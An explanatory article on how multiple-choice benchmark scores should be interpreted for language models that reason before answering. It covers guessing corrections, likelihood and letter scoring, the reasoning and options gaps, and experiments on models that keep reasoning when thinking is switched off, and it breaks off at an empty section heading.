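# Validity of multiple-choice benchmarks for models that reason before answering

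## What a multiple-choice score is and what it is meant to show

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence system knows or can work out. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare models.

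Multiple-choice scores became harder to interpret once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Some evaluators ask for a letter without reasoning, which tends to understate how well a model does for people who use it with reasoning on. Others let the model reason with the answer options in view, which tends to overstate how well it does for people who ask questions without supplying options. Whether either practice is a mistake depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

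### The parts of a question

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses a school science question as an example: heat, light and sound are all different forms of what? The options are (A) fuel, (B) energy, (C) matter and (D) electricity. The question without its options is the *stem*. The correct option, here B, is the *key*, and the three wrong ones are *distractors*. A distractor should tempt some people who don't know the answer. "Electricity" may tempt a pupil who half remembers the lesson, since it is itself a form of energy. "Fuel" probably tempts fewer people.

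*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses notation that makes it easy to see why multiple-choice answers are simpler to grade. Let Q be a question and A_Q the set of all correct responses to it. A *free-form answer* is one that the model writes without seeing any options, and grading it means deciding whether the response R belongs to A_Q. This is hard because A_Q usually contains too many phrasings to list ("energy", "types of energy", "they are all energy"). A multiple-choice question gives the model Q together with one correct answer a and some distractors, so a few lines of code can grade the response by checking whether R = a.

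The drawback of the multiple-choice format is that it changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling one apart from several wrong ones. A model that can do the second may not be able to do the first. Balepur and colleagues point to research in which language models were inconsistent between the two.

Guessing also enters the score. Someone who picks blindly among k options is right with probability 1/k, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If a model knows the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy is

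p + (1 − p)/k

so a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Turning the formula round gives the usual correction for guessing, p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where A is the observed accuracy. The correction is only as good as its assumption that the model either knows or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses at 50%, while a tempting distractor can pull a half-informed model below 25%. The wording of the options may also give the answer away, in which case a model can beat 1/k without reading the stem at all.

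Luck also affects scores on a short test. Random guessing on 198 four-option questions (the size of one well-known benchmark) yields an average of 49.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about six. A model could therefore easily score 28% without knowing any of the answers.

### Why the format spread

Balepur and colleagues trace multiple-choice testing to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. Three years later, the US Army was using the format at scale to assess intelligence. Marking by hand limited its use until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson designed automatic grading systems with IBM. Language-model researchers also adopted the format largely because it is easy to grade. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) traces their use of it to MCTest, a 2013 collection of 660 children's stories with four-option questions, which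 researchers could score without having to judge free text.

Much of the later evidence comes from a few benchmarks. MMLU, which dates from 2020, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. When models began to do well on it, other researchers made MMLU-Pro by removing questions that most models answered correctly and raising the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra incorrect options, as Chandak and colleagues note. GPQA, whose name includes the phrase "Google-proof", is a set of graduate-level science questions. Its hardest portion, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

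Evaluators have also changed how they put the questions. At first they mostly had the model score each option separately by likelihood, which is how probable the model rated that option's text. Then Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that evaluators could put the question and all its options in the prompt and read off the letter the model chose, as in a human exam, and this became standard.

By the mid-2020s, multiple-choice questions made up a large share of published model evaluations. Balepur and colleagues count 32% of the tasks in HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, as multiple-choice, along with 71% of those in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and 79% of those in the Open LLM leaderboard. Raman and colleagues add 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1 and three of the four datasets in OpenAI's post introducing o1-preview, an early reasoning model. OpenAI used the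 format there even though the model's selling point was what it wrote before the answer.

### Models that reason before answering

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A *direct answer* is one with no written reasoning before it. A model that answers 17 × 24 directly has to reach 408 in a single step. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add the two numbers. This works because a language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own, so it can use the results it has written down in later steps.

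*Reasoning training* turns an ordinary language model into a *reasoning model*, which writes a chain of thought by default. Developers usually do this by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable. Developers often show the model examples of good reasoning too, but they don't have to. Before this training, a model may write a chain of thought if asked to think step by step, and will normally give a single letter if asked for one. Afterwards, it is much harder to get the letter alone. Raman and colleagues treat reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1 as unable to give one-token answers, and ran their one-token tests only on ordinary models.

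*Thinking mode* is a setting that turns a model's built-in reasoning on or off, or controls how much it reasons. The options differ between models, even from the same company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list four levels for Gemini 4 Neon, which became generally available on 18 November 2026: LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH (the default) and XHIGH. Gemini 4 Carbon, released the week before, has only LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. Neither list includes "off", and requesting a level named MINIMAL from Neon returns an error, so an evaluator who wants a direct answer from such a model has to get it another way. An accuracy reported for "Gemini 4 Neon" is incomplete without the thinking level. The report should also include the output limit, because thinking counts towards it on these models, and a model that reasons for too long may run out of room before it answers.

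### Validity belongs to a claim

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what someone says it measures. It applies to the interpretation, so a benchmark on its own is neither valid nor invalid. Suppose a model gets 85% on four-option questions from medical exams. That score is good evidence that the model can usually pick the right answer in a medical exam, but much weaker evidence that it will correctly answer 85% of the questions doctors ask it.

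Educators have seen this problem with children. Balepur and colleagues cite work by Ozuru and colleagues on questions that follow a reading passage. Scores on the multiple-choice version correlated with what readers already knew about the subject, and so overestimated how well they had understood the text. The test was meant to measure comprehension, but its scores were better evidence of prior knowledge.

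To judge validity, Chandak and colleagues graded models' free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand, then checked how closely each automatic method agreed with the human grades, answer by answer. This is the right evidence for judging whether a model can produce correct answers to those questions, but it does not show whether the questions resemble the ones users ask.

Most readers of a published score want to know the model's *deployed capability*, meaning how well it does a task under the conditions in which people use it, including its reasoning settings, tools and answer format. Before running anything, an evaluator should therefore write down the claim the score is meant to support and state these conditions in it. An invented example follows.

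> When hospital pharmacists ask this model about drug interactions in their own words, with thinking set to HIGH and a drug database connected, it gives a correct short answer at least 90% of the time.

In a typical benchmark run, an exam board wrote the questions, each question has four options, and the model has no database and must reply with a letter. The run differs from the claim in its users, form of answer, tools and reasoning setting. Some of these differences may be harmless, but the evaluator needs some evidence for assuming so in each case. An evaluator who writes the claim after seeing the results can always narrow it to fit the best score without anyone noticing, perhaps even without realizing it themselves.

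A model's score can also depend on the interface people use to reach it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states this conclusion in its title (an API is the channel through which software, including most benchmark code, calls a model). Its grading rules include a special mark for replies that ask for clarification, refuse, or summarise the question, which suggests that models in a chat window sometimes respond to ordinary multiple-choice items in these ways.

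### Two errors that can nearly cancel

Suppose the claim is about people who let the model reason and give it no options, and the available score comes from direct answers to multiple-choice questions. The score then departs from the claim in two ways at once, and a little arithmetic separates them. Let D be the accuracy of direct multiple-choice answers, M the accuracy on the same multiple-choice questions when the model reasons first, and F the accuracy of free-form answers with reasoning. Then

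D − F = (D − M) + (M − F)

which is true of any three numbers, since M cancels. It is useful because each bracket changes one thing only. Between D and M the options stay and reasoning comes in. Between M and F the reasoning stays and the options go. The *reasoning gap* is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy with direct answers, on the same questions in the same format, so the first bracket is the reasoning gap with its sign reversed. The *options gap*, accuracy with the options shown minus accuracy on free-form answers, with reasoning allowed in both, is the second.

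In an invented example, a model scores 70% with direct answers, 85% when it reasons over the options, and 75% when it reasons and composes its own answer. The identity gives −15 + 10 = −5. The direct score is only five points too low, which many people would accept, but that gap is the sum of two errors that are each at least twice as large. If the evaluator fixes only the missing reasoning, the score rises to 85%, which is ten points too high and therefore a worse guide to the model's performance in use.

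We also can't assume that the errors cancel in the same way for every model. The table adds a second invented model.

| Accuracy or difference, in percentage points (invented) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiple choice (D) | 70 | 74 |
| Reasoned multiple choice (M) | 85 | 79 |
| Reasoned free-form (F) | 75 | 77 |
| Reasoning gap (M − D) | 15 | 5 |
| Options gap (M − F) | 10 | 2 |
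| Total error of the direct score (D − F) | −5 | −3 |

X leads Y by six points on multiple choice with reasoning, but Y is better by two points for people who supply no options. Chandak and colleagues found that the rankings of several real models also changed when they graded free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason over the options than when they had to answer in free text.

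Guessing accounts for some of an options gap. If model X can produce the right answer to 75% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, guessing will add an average of 6.25 points to its score. The other 3.75 points of its ten-point gap would come from other strategies, such as eliminating wrong options or using hints in the wording. For a reader who wants to predict free-form performance, all ten points are error, whatever their source.

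The identity holds only if all three conditions use the same questions, so questions that make no sense without their options, such as "which of the following is true?", have to be removed. When Raman and colleagues removed these from MMLU-Pro, along with stems that were not complete sentences, 7,130 of the original 12,032 questions were left. An evaluator has to recompute D and M on the remaining questions, because the published figures are for the full set.

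Another route from D to F removes the options first and then lets the model reason. If model X had a direct free-form accuracy of 50%, the options would be worth 20 points without reasoning, reasoning would be worth 25 points without options, and the total would still be −5. The split depends on the route because options and reasoning interact. A model that reasons can use the options in ways it cannot without reasoning, and it may also benefit less from them. Neither split is the true one, but the route through M is more practical because developers often publish that score.

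F is still a benchmark score. It is closer to actual use than D or M because the model reasons and writes its own answer, but none of the three includes the pharmacists' database or the way they phrase questions.

### When choosing among options is the real task

Some tasks include options in normal use. A program may sort customer emails into six folders, or an agent may choose its next action from a list. Balepur and colleagues add the case of a model that judges or re-ranks answers written by others. In these tasks the options gap is not an error, because the model will have the options in use too. If the program also has no time to reason, the direct score is the right one to use, and a score obtained with reasoning would overstate how well the program will perform.

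Companies began selling this as a service in the autumn of 2026. *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a startup named TypeSafe AI launched the first so-called decision model, Jev, in mid-September and had a million users within days. OpenAI made a similar service generally available on 22 October. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a service for questions with "bounded answers", such as how to classify an input or where to route a request, and puts it at up to ten times the speed of the same model through the company's ordinary interface. Google followed on 11 November with a service that *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises as making fast and calibrated decisions.

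Google's Gemini Decision 1 accepts three kinds of question: yes or no, multiple choice, and a rating on a user-defined scale. It writes no chain of thought. According to a passage that Deutscher quotes from Google, it "scores options without token-by-token decoding" and has a median end-to-end delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds with contexts of up to 16,000 tokens. Direct multiple-choice accuracy comes close to measuring what such a product does.

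MMLU is not necessarily a good test of an email sorter. Balepur and colleagues don't count classification as multiple choice in the strict sense, because its labels are the same for every item and, unlike exam distractors, aren't meant to mislead. A better test uses the product's own labels on its own inputs. It should also measure confidence, because two sorters with equal accuracy can differ a good deal in how often they are confidently wrong. Gemini Decision 1 returns a confidence score with each answer, which an application can use to determine whether to act on that answer. Google's developer guide, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, shows how to get similar information from an ordinary model's log probabilities. In its example of sorting text by sentiment, these convert to about 98% for "neutral", 0.8% for "positive" and 0.4% for "negative". The guide suggests sending less clear cases to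 a person.

Raman and colleagues report that 7.2% of user requests resemble multiple choice, and credit the figure to Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*. In fact, Balepur and colleagues derived it from Ouyang's data by adding requests for evaluation (4.3%) to requests for comparison (2.9%). Neither kind of request has to include a list of options. In one of Ouyang's examples of evaluation, a user asks ChatGPT to mark a résumé out of 100. The figure is better read as an upper bound on requests to judge something that already exists, and the share of real multiple-choice questions must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

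The underlying data are old and were never a random sample. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-4 label 94,145 pieces of conversation from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to upload. Three graduate students checked 100 labels and found none plainly incorrect. Coding help made up 19.9% of the requests and writing help 21.3%, and almost all requests called for free-form text. In the 2,911 public research datasets the team also examined, question answering and text classification together made up more than two thirds.

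More recent work supports this but doesn't settle the number. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model label 500 requests from WildChat, a public corpus of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 75% had more than one valid answer, including 89 requests with an unlimited number. Questions with only one correct answer represent such requests poorly. But WildChat may not be typical either. *How2Everything* (2026) compared it with figures that Chatterji and colleagues published in 2025 for ChatGPT itself, and found systematic differences in what people ask for. The ChatGPT figures put specific information at 18.3% of conversations, editing or critique of a text at 10.6%, tutoring at 10.2% and how-to advice at 8.5%. These categories describe the purpose of a conversation rather than the format of its questions, so a tutoring session may well include a multiple-choice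 question that a student pasted in from homework.

All of these counts come from chats typed by people. They exclude calls from one program to another, where most classification and routing happens, so models could be making a very large number of choices between given options even if few chats ask for one. An evaluator who has the product's logs can get a better estimate by sampling a few hundred requests at random and counting how many include answer options.

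## Scoring answers given without reasoning

Evaluators can get a direct answer to a multiple-choice question in four ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option or to its letter, in which case the model writes nothing. They can also have the model write an answer, either by asking for the answer alone or by beginning the reply and stopping the model a few words later. People describe the results of all four methods as accuracy without reasoning, but the same model can score more than ten points higher with one method than with another.

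### The likelihood of each option's text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can work out how probable any piece of text is according to the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the steps that their Language Model Evaluation Harness, a popular piece of benchmark software, follows. The program joins the question x to the text of one option y, runs the model once over the joined text, and reads off the probability of each token of the option given everything before it. Adding the logarithms gives the option's log-likelihood:

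log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The program repeats this for every option and counts the one with the highest total as the model's answer. It gives the model only one option at a time, as a possible continuation of the question.

In an invented example, a question asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and one distractor is "It is colder". Suppose the model gives the distractor's three words probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10 in turn, each based on the words before it. Their product is 0.008, which has a natural logarithm of −4.83. The key, "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster", has eight words with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30. These are higher on average than the distractor's, but their product is only 0.00047 because there are more of them. The table adds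 two more distractors and treats each word as one token.

| Option (invented probabilities) | Tokens | Characters | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is colder | 3 | 12 | **−4.83** | −1.61 | −0.40 |
| Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster (key) | 8 | 45 | −7.67 | **−0.96** | **−0.17** |
| Metal is heavier | 3 | 16 | −6.21 | −2.07 | −0.39 |
| Wood makes its own heat | 5 | 23 | −12.02 | −2.40 | −0.52 |

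The model gets the question wrong when the evaluator scores the options by raw log-likelihood. The same model gets it right when the evaluator divides each option's total log-likelihood by the option's length, in either tokens or characters.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect, which favours long distractors made of predictable words. Another wrong option of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, would have a log-likelihood of −9.16, well below the key's, but its score per token would be −0.92, higher than the key's. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that the usual length correction frequently favours long answers, and proposes replacing it with a calculation that includes an explicit prior over answer length. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports a case in which the options differed only slightly in length and most models still scored lower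 with the correction than without it.

The unit of length matters too. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models could assign the same probability to every string and still get different scores per token, because they split text into tokens differently. The harness therefore divides by the number of bytes, which for plain English text equals the number of characters.

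Another correction compares an option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". Suppose "It is colder" has a probability of 0.0004 after the neutral prompt and the key has 0.0000005. The question has then made the distractor 20 times as probable and the key about 930 times as probable, so the key scores higher. Robinson and Wingate pointed out in their preprint, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), that a text may be likely because it answers the question or only because people often write it. This correction addresses that problem, but it requires an extra run of the model for each option.

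No single correction is best for every dataset. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, compares several corrections on each dataset across 15 models. Some datasets need no correction, such as those whose only options are "yes" and "no". Readers of a likelihood score therefore need to know which correction the evaluator used, and ideally whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.

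### The probability of each option's letter

In the letter method, the prompt lists all the options with their labels and ends in "Answer:". The program picks whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the next token. One run is enough, and length no longer matters because every candidate is one token long. But the model now has to match an answer to a letter, which weak models do badly. In tests by Biderman and colleagues on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% by option text and 26.6% by letter, about what guessing would give. Mistral-7B did better by letter, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% by option text.

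Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found a similar dependence on size. Scoring the option text gave a more useful signal for models of two billion parameters, while scoring the letters became increasingly competitive for larger ones. They also scored six small Norwegian models trained on different collections of text, using two plausible setups. The two setups ranked the models in largely reverse order, and the training collection that came first in one came last in the other. The setups also differed in other ways, including the length correction and the method of averaging, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to the choice between text and letters.

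With conversational models, this method can also record a different answer from the one the model would have written. Suppose that after "Answer:" on the spoon question, the model assigns probabilities of 0.04 to "A", 0.03 to "B", 0.02 to "C", 0.01 to "D" and a total of 0.90 to words such as "The" and "Sure". The program records A, the most probable letter. If the model had written a full response, it would most likely have begun with one of those other words and might have ended by choosing B.

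In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models MMLU questions, told them to give a single letter, and compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the text the model then wrote. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, 13.2% for the largest, and 9.0% for Mixtral. Reading the text instead of the first token raised the small Llama's accuracy from 34.9% to 41.0%, but Mixtral's only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the mismatch, because disagreements can leave the total almost unchanged if each method is right where the other is wrong, or if both are wrong in different ways.

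The same team found that a formatting example could sway the first token. On survey questions, a made-up example ending in "Answer: C" led the largest Llama 2 model to put C first about 85% of the time. All six models are now old and none was trained to reason, so the mismatch rates are only of historical interest. But the problem may well be worse in a model that normally begins its reply with a chain of thought, because the letter is read from a position where the model would hardly ever answer.

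### Why evaluators still skip the reasoning

One reason to score answers given without reasoning is that they cost less to produce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that two small models used about one token per question for direct answers, compared with 197 and 245 tokens for a chain of thought. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of a model that predicts events, forced answers were 50 to 70 times cheaper than reasoned ones. Savings like these may determine whether someone can test hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

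Checkpoints are often *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. A base model may follow a question with another question instead of answering it. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as a reason why ranking the options by probability made sense for early models such as GPT-3. Probabilities can also reveal slow progress. Qian and colleagues score the key's probability directly, as well as accuracy. If that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while a distractor stays at 0.35, the probability score triples but accuracy does not change.

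The methods are also repeatable, because the program draws no random samples and doesn't have to find an answer inside free text. In practice this holds best for models that evaluators run on their own machines. Many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues complain. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) also reports an experiment in which one provider's service returned different text for the same request, even without sampling.

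### Asking for the answer, or beginning it

A *requested direct answer* needs only an instruction such as "give only the final answer", so it works with any model, but the instruction doesn't prevent the model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition.

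In a *forced direct answer*, the evaluator writes the start of the reply and the model continues it. Ariel's team wrote the start of an answer box and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which leaves little room for working. On one benchmark, they also ran a version that restricted the model to the permitted answers, so that every reply was readable. On a multiple-choice question with a one-token limit, that version is the same as the letter method, but with a more natural lead-in.

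The choice between asking a model for the answer alone and forcing it to give only the answer can matter more than the effect under study. Ariel's team tested the commercial model Qwen4-Max on competition mathematics with its built-in reasoning switched off. Chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had written at length in reply to 79% of the requests for the answer alone, so its score on those requests already included much of the benefit of reasoning. An evaluator can partly correct for this using the lengths of the replies. These questions were not multiple-choice, and the gap may be smaller on questions that are.

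This complicates the best-known account of where reasoning helps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. The paper also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

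Sprague's team checked that their direct prompts put the answer early in the reply, so leaked reasoning is a weaker objection to their experiments than to the literature they summarised. The equals sign is a rough marker because it may appear only in the model's working, not in the question. A larger limitation is that the work dates from September 2024, when the typical model reasoned because a prompt told it to. Reasoning training could have changed both how much a chain of thought adds and how well a model answers without one.

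Measurements from 2026 mostly agree on which kinds of task suffer when models answer without reasoning, and the losses on arithmetic are severe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, removing the chain of thought cut accuracy on grade-school word problems from 85% to 9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 20% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models did better without it at recommending films and spotting humorous misspellings of names. Reasoning added little in forecasting, where a model forced to answer without it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning freely raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

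An evaluator who sees a direct score far below chance should read some of the replies before drawing conclusions about ability. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5, asked to label texts as positive or negative, was right 3% of the time with direct prompts and 79% with a chain of thought. The paper concludes that the model cannot work without reasoning, and says that changing the wording of the prompt did not help. But picking one of the two labels at random would be right about half the time. A score of 3% means that nearly all the replies either were unusable or gave the wrong label, and the first seems much more likely.

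### An experiment with six ways of asking

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested directly whether models stop reasoning when told to. They used three sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 32B and 235B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. BoolQ and StrategyQA supplied yes/no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro multiple choice, and GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems with open answers. Each question also came with a request to put the final answer in a box, and there were six modes:

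1. Thinking mode on.
2. Thinking mode off, with no further instruction.
3. Thinking off, plus "Think step by step."
4. Thinking off, with a short lead-in allowed but no explanation.
5. Thinking off, plus "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."
6. Thinking off, with the reply already begun: "The answer is", followed by an open answer box.

The researchers tested only the four Qwen and DeepSeek models in the sixth mode, because they could not confirm that the other two would continue a reply someone else had begun. Gemini's thinking had no "off" setting, so the researchers used "minimal".

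Lei's team measured visible reasoning in three ways. The first is the share of replies that contain a readable answer and nothing else of substance. The second is another model's score for how closely any extra text relates to the question. On a question about US military spending, Qwen3-235B wrote only "The correct answer is:" before its letter, which scored 0.31, while DeepSeek's short statement of the actual share of GDP scored 0.90. Relevant text may still contain no reasoning, so for the third measure GPT-5.5 judged whether the extra text included a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with this judge 98.8% of the time on average.

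Models often still reasoned in their replies when thinking was switched off. In the second mode, the judge found explicit inference in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and almost all to open questions. The strict instruction greatly reduced explicit inference, except on open questions.

| Percent | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with explicit inference, thinking off (six models) | 5.15 | 45.57 | 99.69 |
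| Replies with explicit inference, strict instruction (six models) | 0.12 | 5.39 | 62.00 |
| Mean accuracy, thinking off (four models) | 83.85 | 77.68 | 83.78 |
| Mean accuracy, strict instruction (four models) | 83.93 | 72.68 | 71.60 |
| Mean accuracy, reply begun for the model (four models) | 74.66 | 59.93 | 32.76 |

Multiple-choice results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B gave the bare answer to nearly every MMLU question. Its accuracy was the same as with thinking merely turned off in philosophy (78.5%) and marketing (93.6%), but fell from 92% to 72% in abstract algebra and from 85.7% to 65.9% in formal logic. The last two sets are small, with 100 and 126 questions, but the pattern matches the one Sprague's team described. GPT-5.4 also followed the instruction almost perfectly, and lost nothing on MMLU, 4.2 points on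 MMLU-Pro and 28.5 on MATH. Scoring direct answers may therefore understate a model's ability only slightly on a broad knowledge test, but can understate it greatly on a mathematical one.

The scores with thinking off are poor substitutes for scores with reasoning, even though some of those replies contained reasoning. The score with thinking on is also flawed for Qwen3-32B, which got 65.9% on MMLU-Pro with thinking on and 69.1% with it off, probably because a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply cut off some chains of thought. Qwen3-235B, which had twice that limit, scored 82.0% with thinking on, 77.9% with it off and 76.3% under the strict instruction.

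### The same questions in three formats

Mathematics benchmarks are usually open-ended and knowledge benchmarks are usually multiple choice, so the differences between columns in the table could come from the subject or the format. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues rewrote MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with numerical answers as yes/no and open-ended questions. One question gives the diagonal of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and asks for the area. The original offers 2500, 2, 50 and 25 as options, the yes/no version asks whether 50 is correct, and the open version asks for the number without offering any options.

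With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open ones. The judge found explicit inference in 37% of yes/no replies, 87% of multiple-choice replies and 90% of open replies. The format alone changes how much a model writes, and the largest difference is between yes/no and multiple choice. Multiple choice was much closer to open questions here than in the main experiment, presumably because nearly all of these items need a calculation.

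Accuracy was 78.9% for yes/no questions, 77.8% for multiple choice and 52.6% for open answers. The first two scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right but fewer of the multiple-choice ones. The usual correction for guessing lowers the yes/no score to about 58%. It would lower the multiple-choice score to about 70% if every question had four options, as in MMLU, and to about 75% if every question had ten, as many in MMLU-Pro do, so the corrected score for this mixture should lie between the two. The model was therefore worse at checking a proposed number than it appears from the raw scores.

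The strict instruction led Qwen3-32B to give a bare answer to 94% of the multiple-choice versions, and its accuracy on them dropped from 77.8% to 52.9%. The same instruction had lowered its accuracy on MMLU as a whole by only about two points.

### Does beginning the reply break the model?

The last row of the table shows the largest losses, but these don't measure only the value of reasoning. The researchers removed reasoning by beginning the reply themselves, which also meant the model had to complete formatting it had not chosen. If it did so incorrectly, it lost the mark whether or not it knew the answer.

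DeepSeek's results show that this objection is serious. DeepSeek produced 1,854 of the 1,856 replies in which the first box was empty, unclosed or otherwise unreadable. One had an empty box followed by "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory", and was counted as no answer. On multiple choice, about 930 of DeepSeek's 2,000 replies were unusable in this way, and its accuracy was 43.45%. About 81% of its usable replies were correct, which is roughly the accuracy the paper's averages imply for DeepSeek under the strict instruction. This suggests that most of its loss in accuracy on multiple choice came from unreadable boxes, but doesn't prove it, because the usable replies are not a random sample.

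The other models gave different results. Qwen3-32B averaged about 69.2% across MMLU and MMLU-Pro with the strict instruction and 68.1% when the researchers began its reply. The two averages cover different numbers of questions, and a one-point gap is within chance. The two methods agree for a model that follows the instruction and closes its box. Qwen3-235B scored about eight points lower when the researchers began its reply, but it had still reasoned visibly in 27% of its multiple-choice replies under the strict instruction, and the team had also moved it from a commercial service to their own machines. Lei's comparison includes other changes of this kind, such as a different version of DeepSeek, so the average fall from 77.68% to 59.93% is a poor estimate of how much reasoning improves multiple-choice scores.

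Bad formatting can't explain most of the fall on open questions. The three Qwen models gave very few unusable boxed answers there, but still got only 19% to 41% right. Qwen3-32B had already dropped from 93.4% to 44.4% on GSM8K when the researchers just told it to answer directly. These problems take several steps, and a model that has to give a number before working through them often gets it wrong. Some replies then worked through the problem and gave a different answer, but Lei's team scored only the first box. That is the right rule for measuring a direct answer, but the first box could still contain reasoning. Without a short length limit, Qwen3-235B once wrote its whole calculation inside it.

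In a more direct test, Ariel and colleagues looked at competition mathematics questions to which a model had given a short answer when asked, so that it had little room to reason under either method. Requested answers were right 24.3% of the time and forced answers 27.9%, so beginning the reply did not generally lower accuracy across their 29 open models. The answers of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changed unusually when they began its reply, and they repeated their analyses without it.

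An evaluator can make the same check on any model that allows both methods. The evaluator counts unusable replies separately from wrong ones, then compares the two scores on the questions where the model gave a short answer when asked for one. If the scores agree, the forced score is probably a fair measure of what the model can do without written reasoning. The lead-in has to go at the start of the model's reply. When Lei's team put it at the end of the user's message instead, the models mostly behaved as if it weren't there.

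Commercial models often allow only one of the methods. According to Ariel's team, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. If the provider also doesn't let the evaluator write the start of the reply, the evaluator can only ask for a direct answer, and the model may still do hidden reasoning before giving it.

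## Checking whether the model reasoned anyway

When Ariel and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 3 for only the final answers to GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, both models got about 56% right. Much of Llama's score, however, came from answers in which it had room to reason. Its replies ran past 16 tokens 41% of the time, while Mistral's almost never did. When the researchers began the replies themselves and cut them short, Llama's score dropped to about 35%, while Mistral's stayed at 56%.

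A model tested without reasoning may still reason, either in its visible reply or in text that the provider doesn't show. Switching off thinking mode doesn't reliably prevent reasoning in the visible reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) finds that models with such a switch only partly suppress their reasoning when thinking is off, and *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the accuracy that models gain from reinforcement learning with thinking off to leaked reasoning. Leaked reasoning usually raises the "no reasoning" score, which makes the gap between scores with and without reasoning look smaller than it is.

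### Counting long answers

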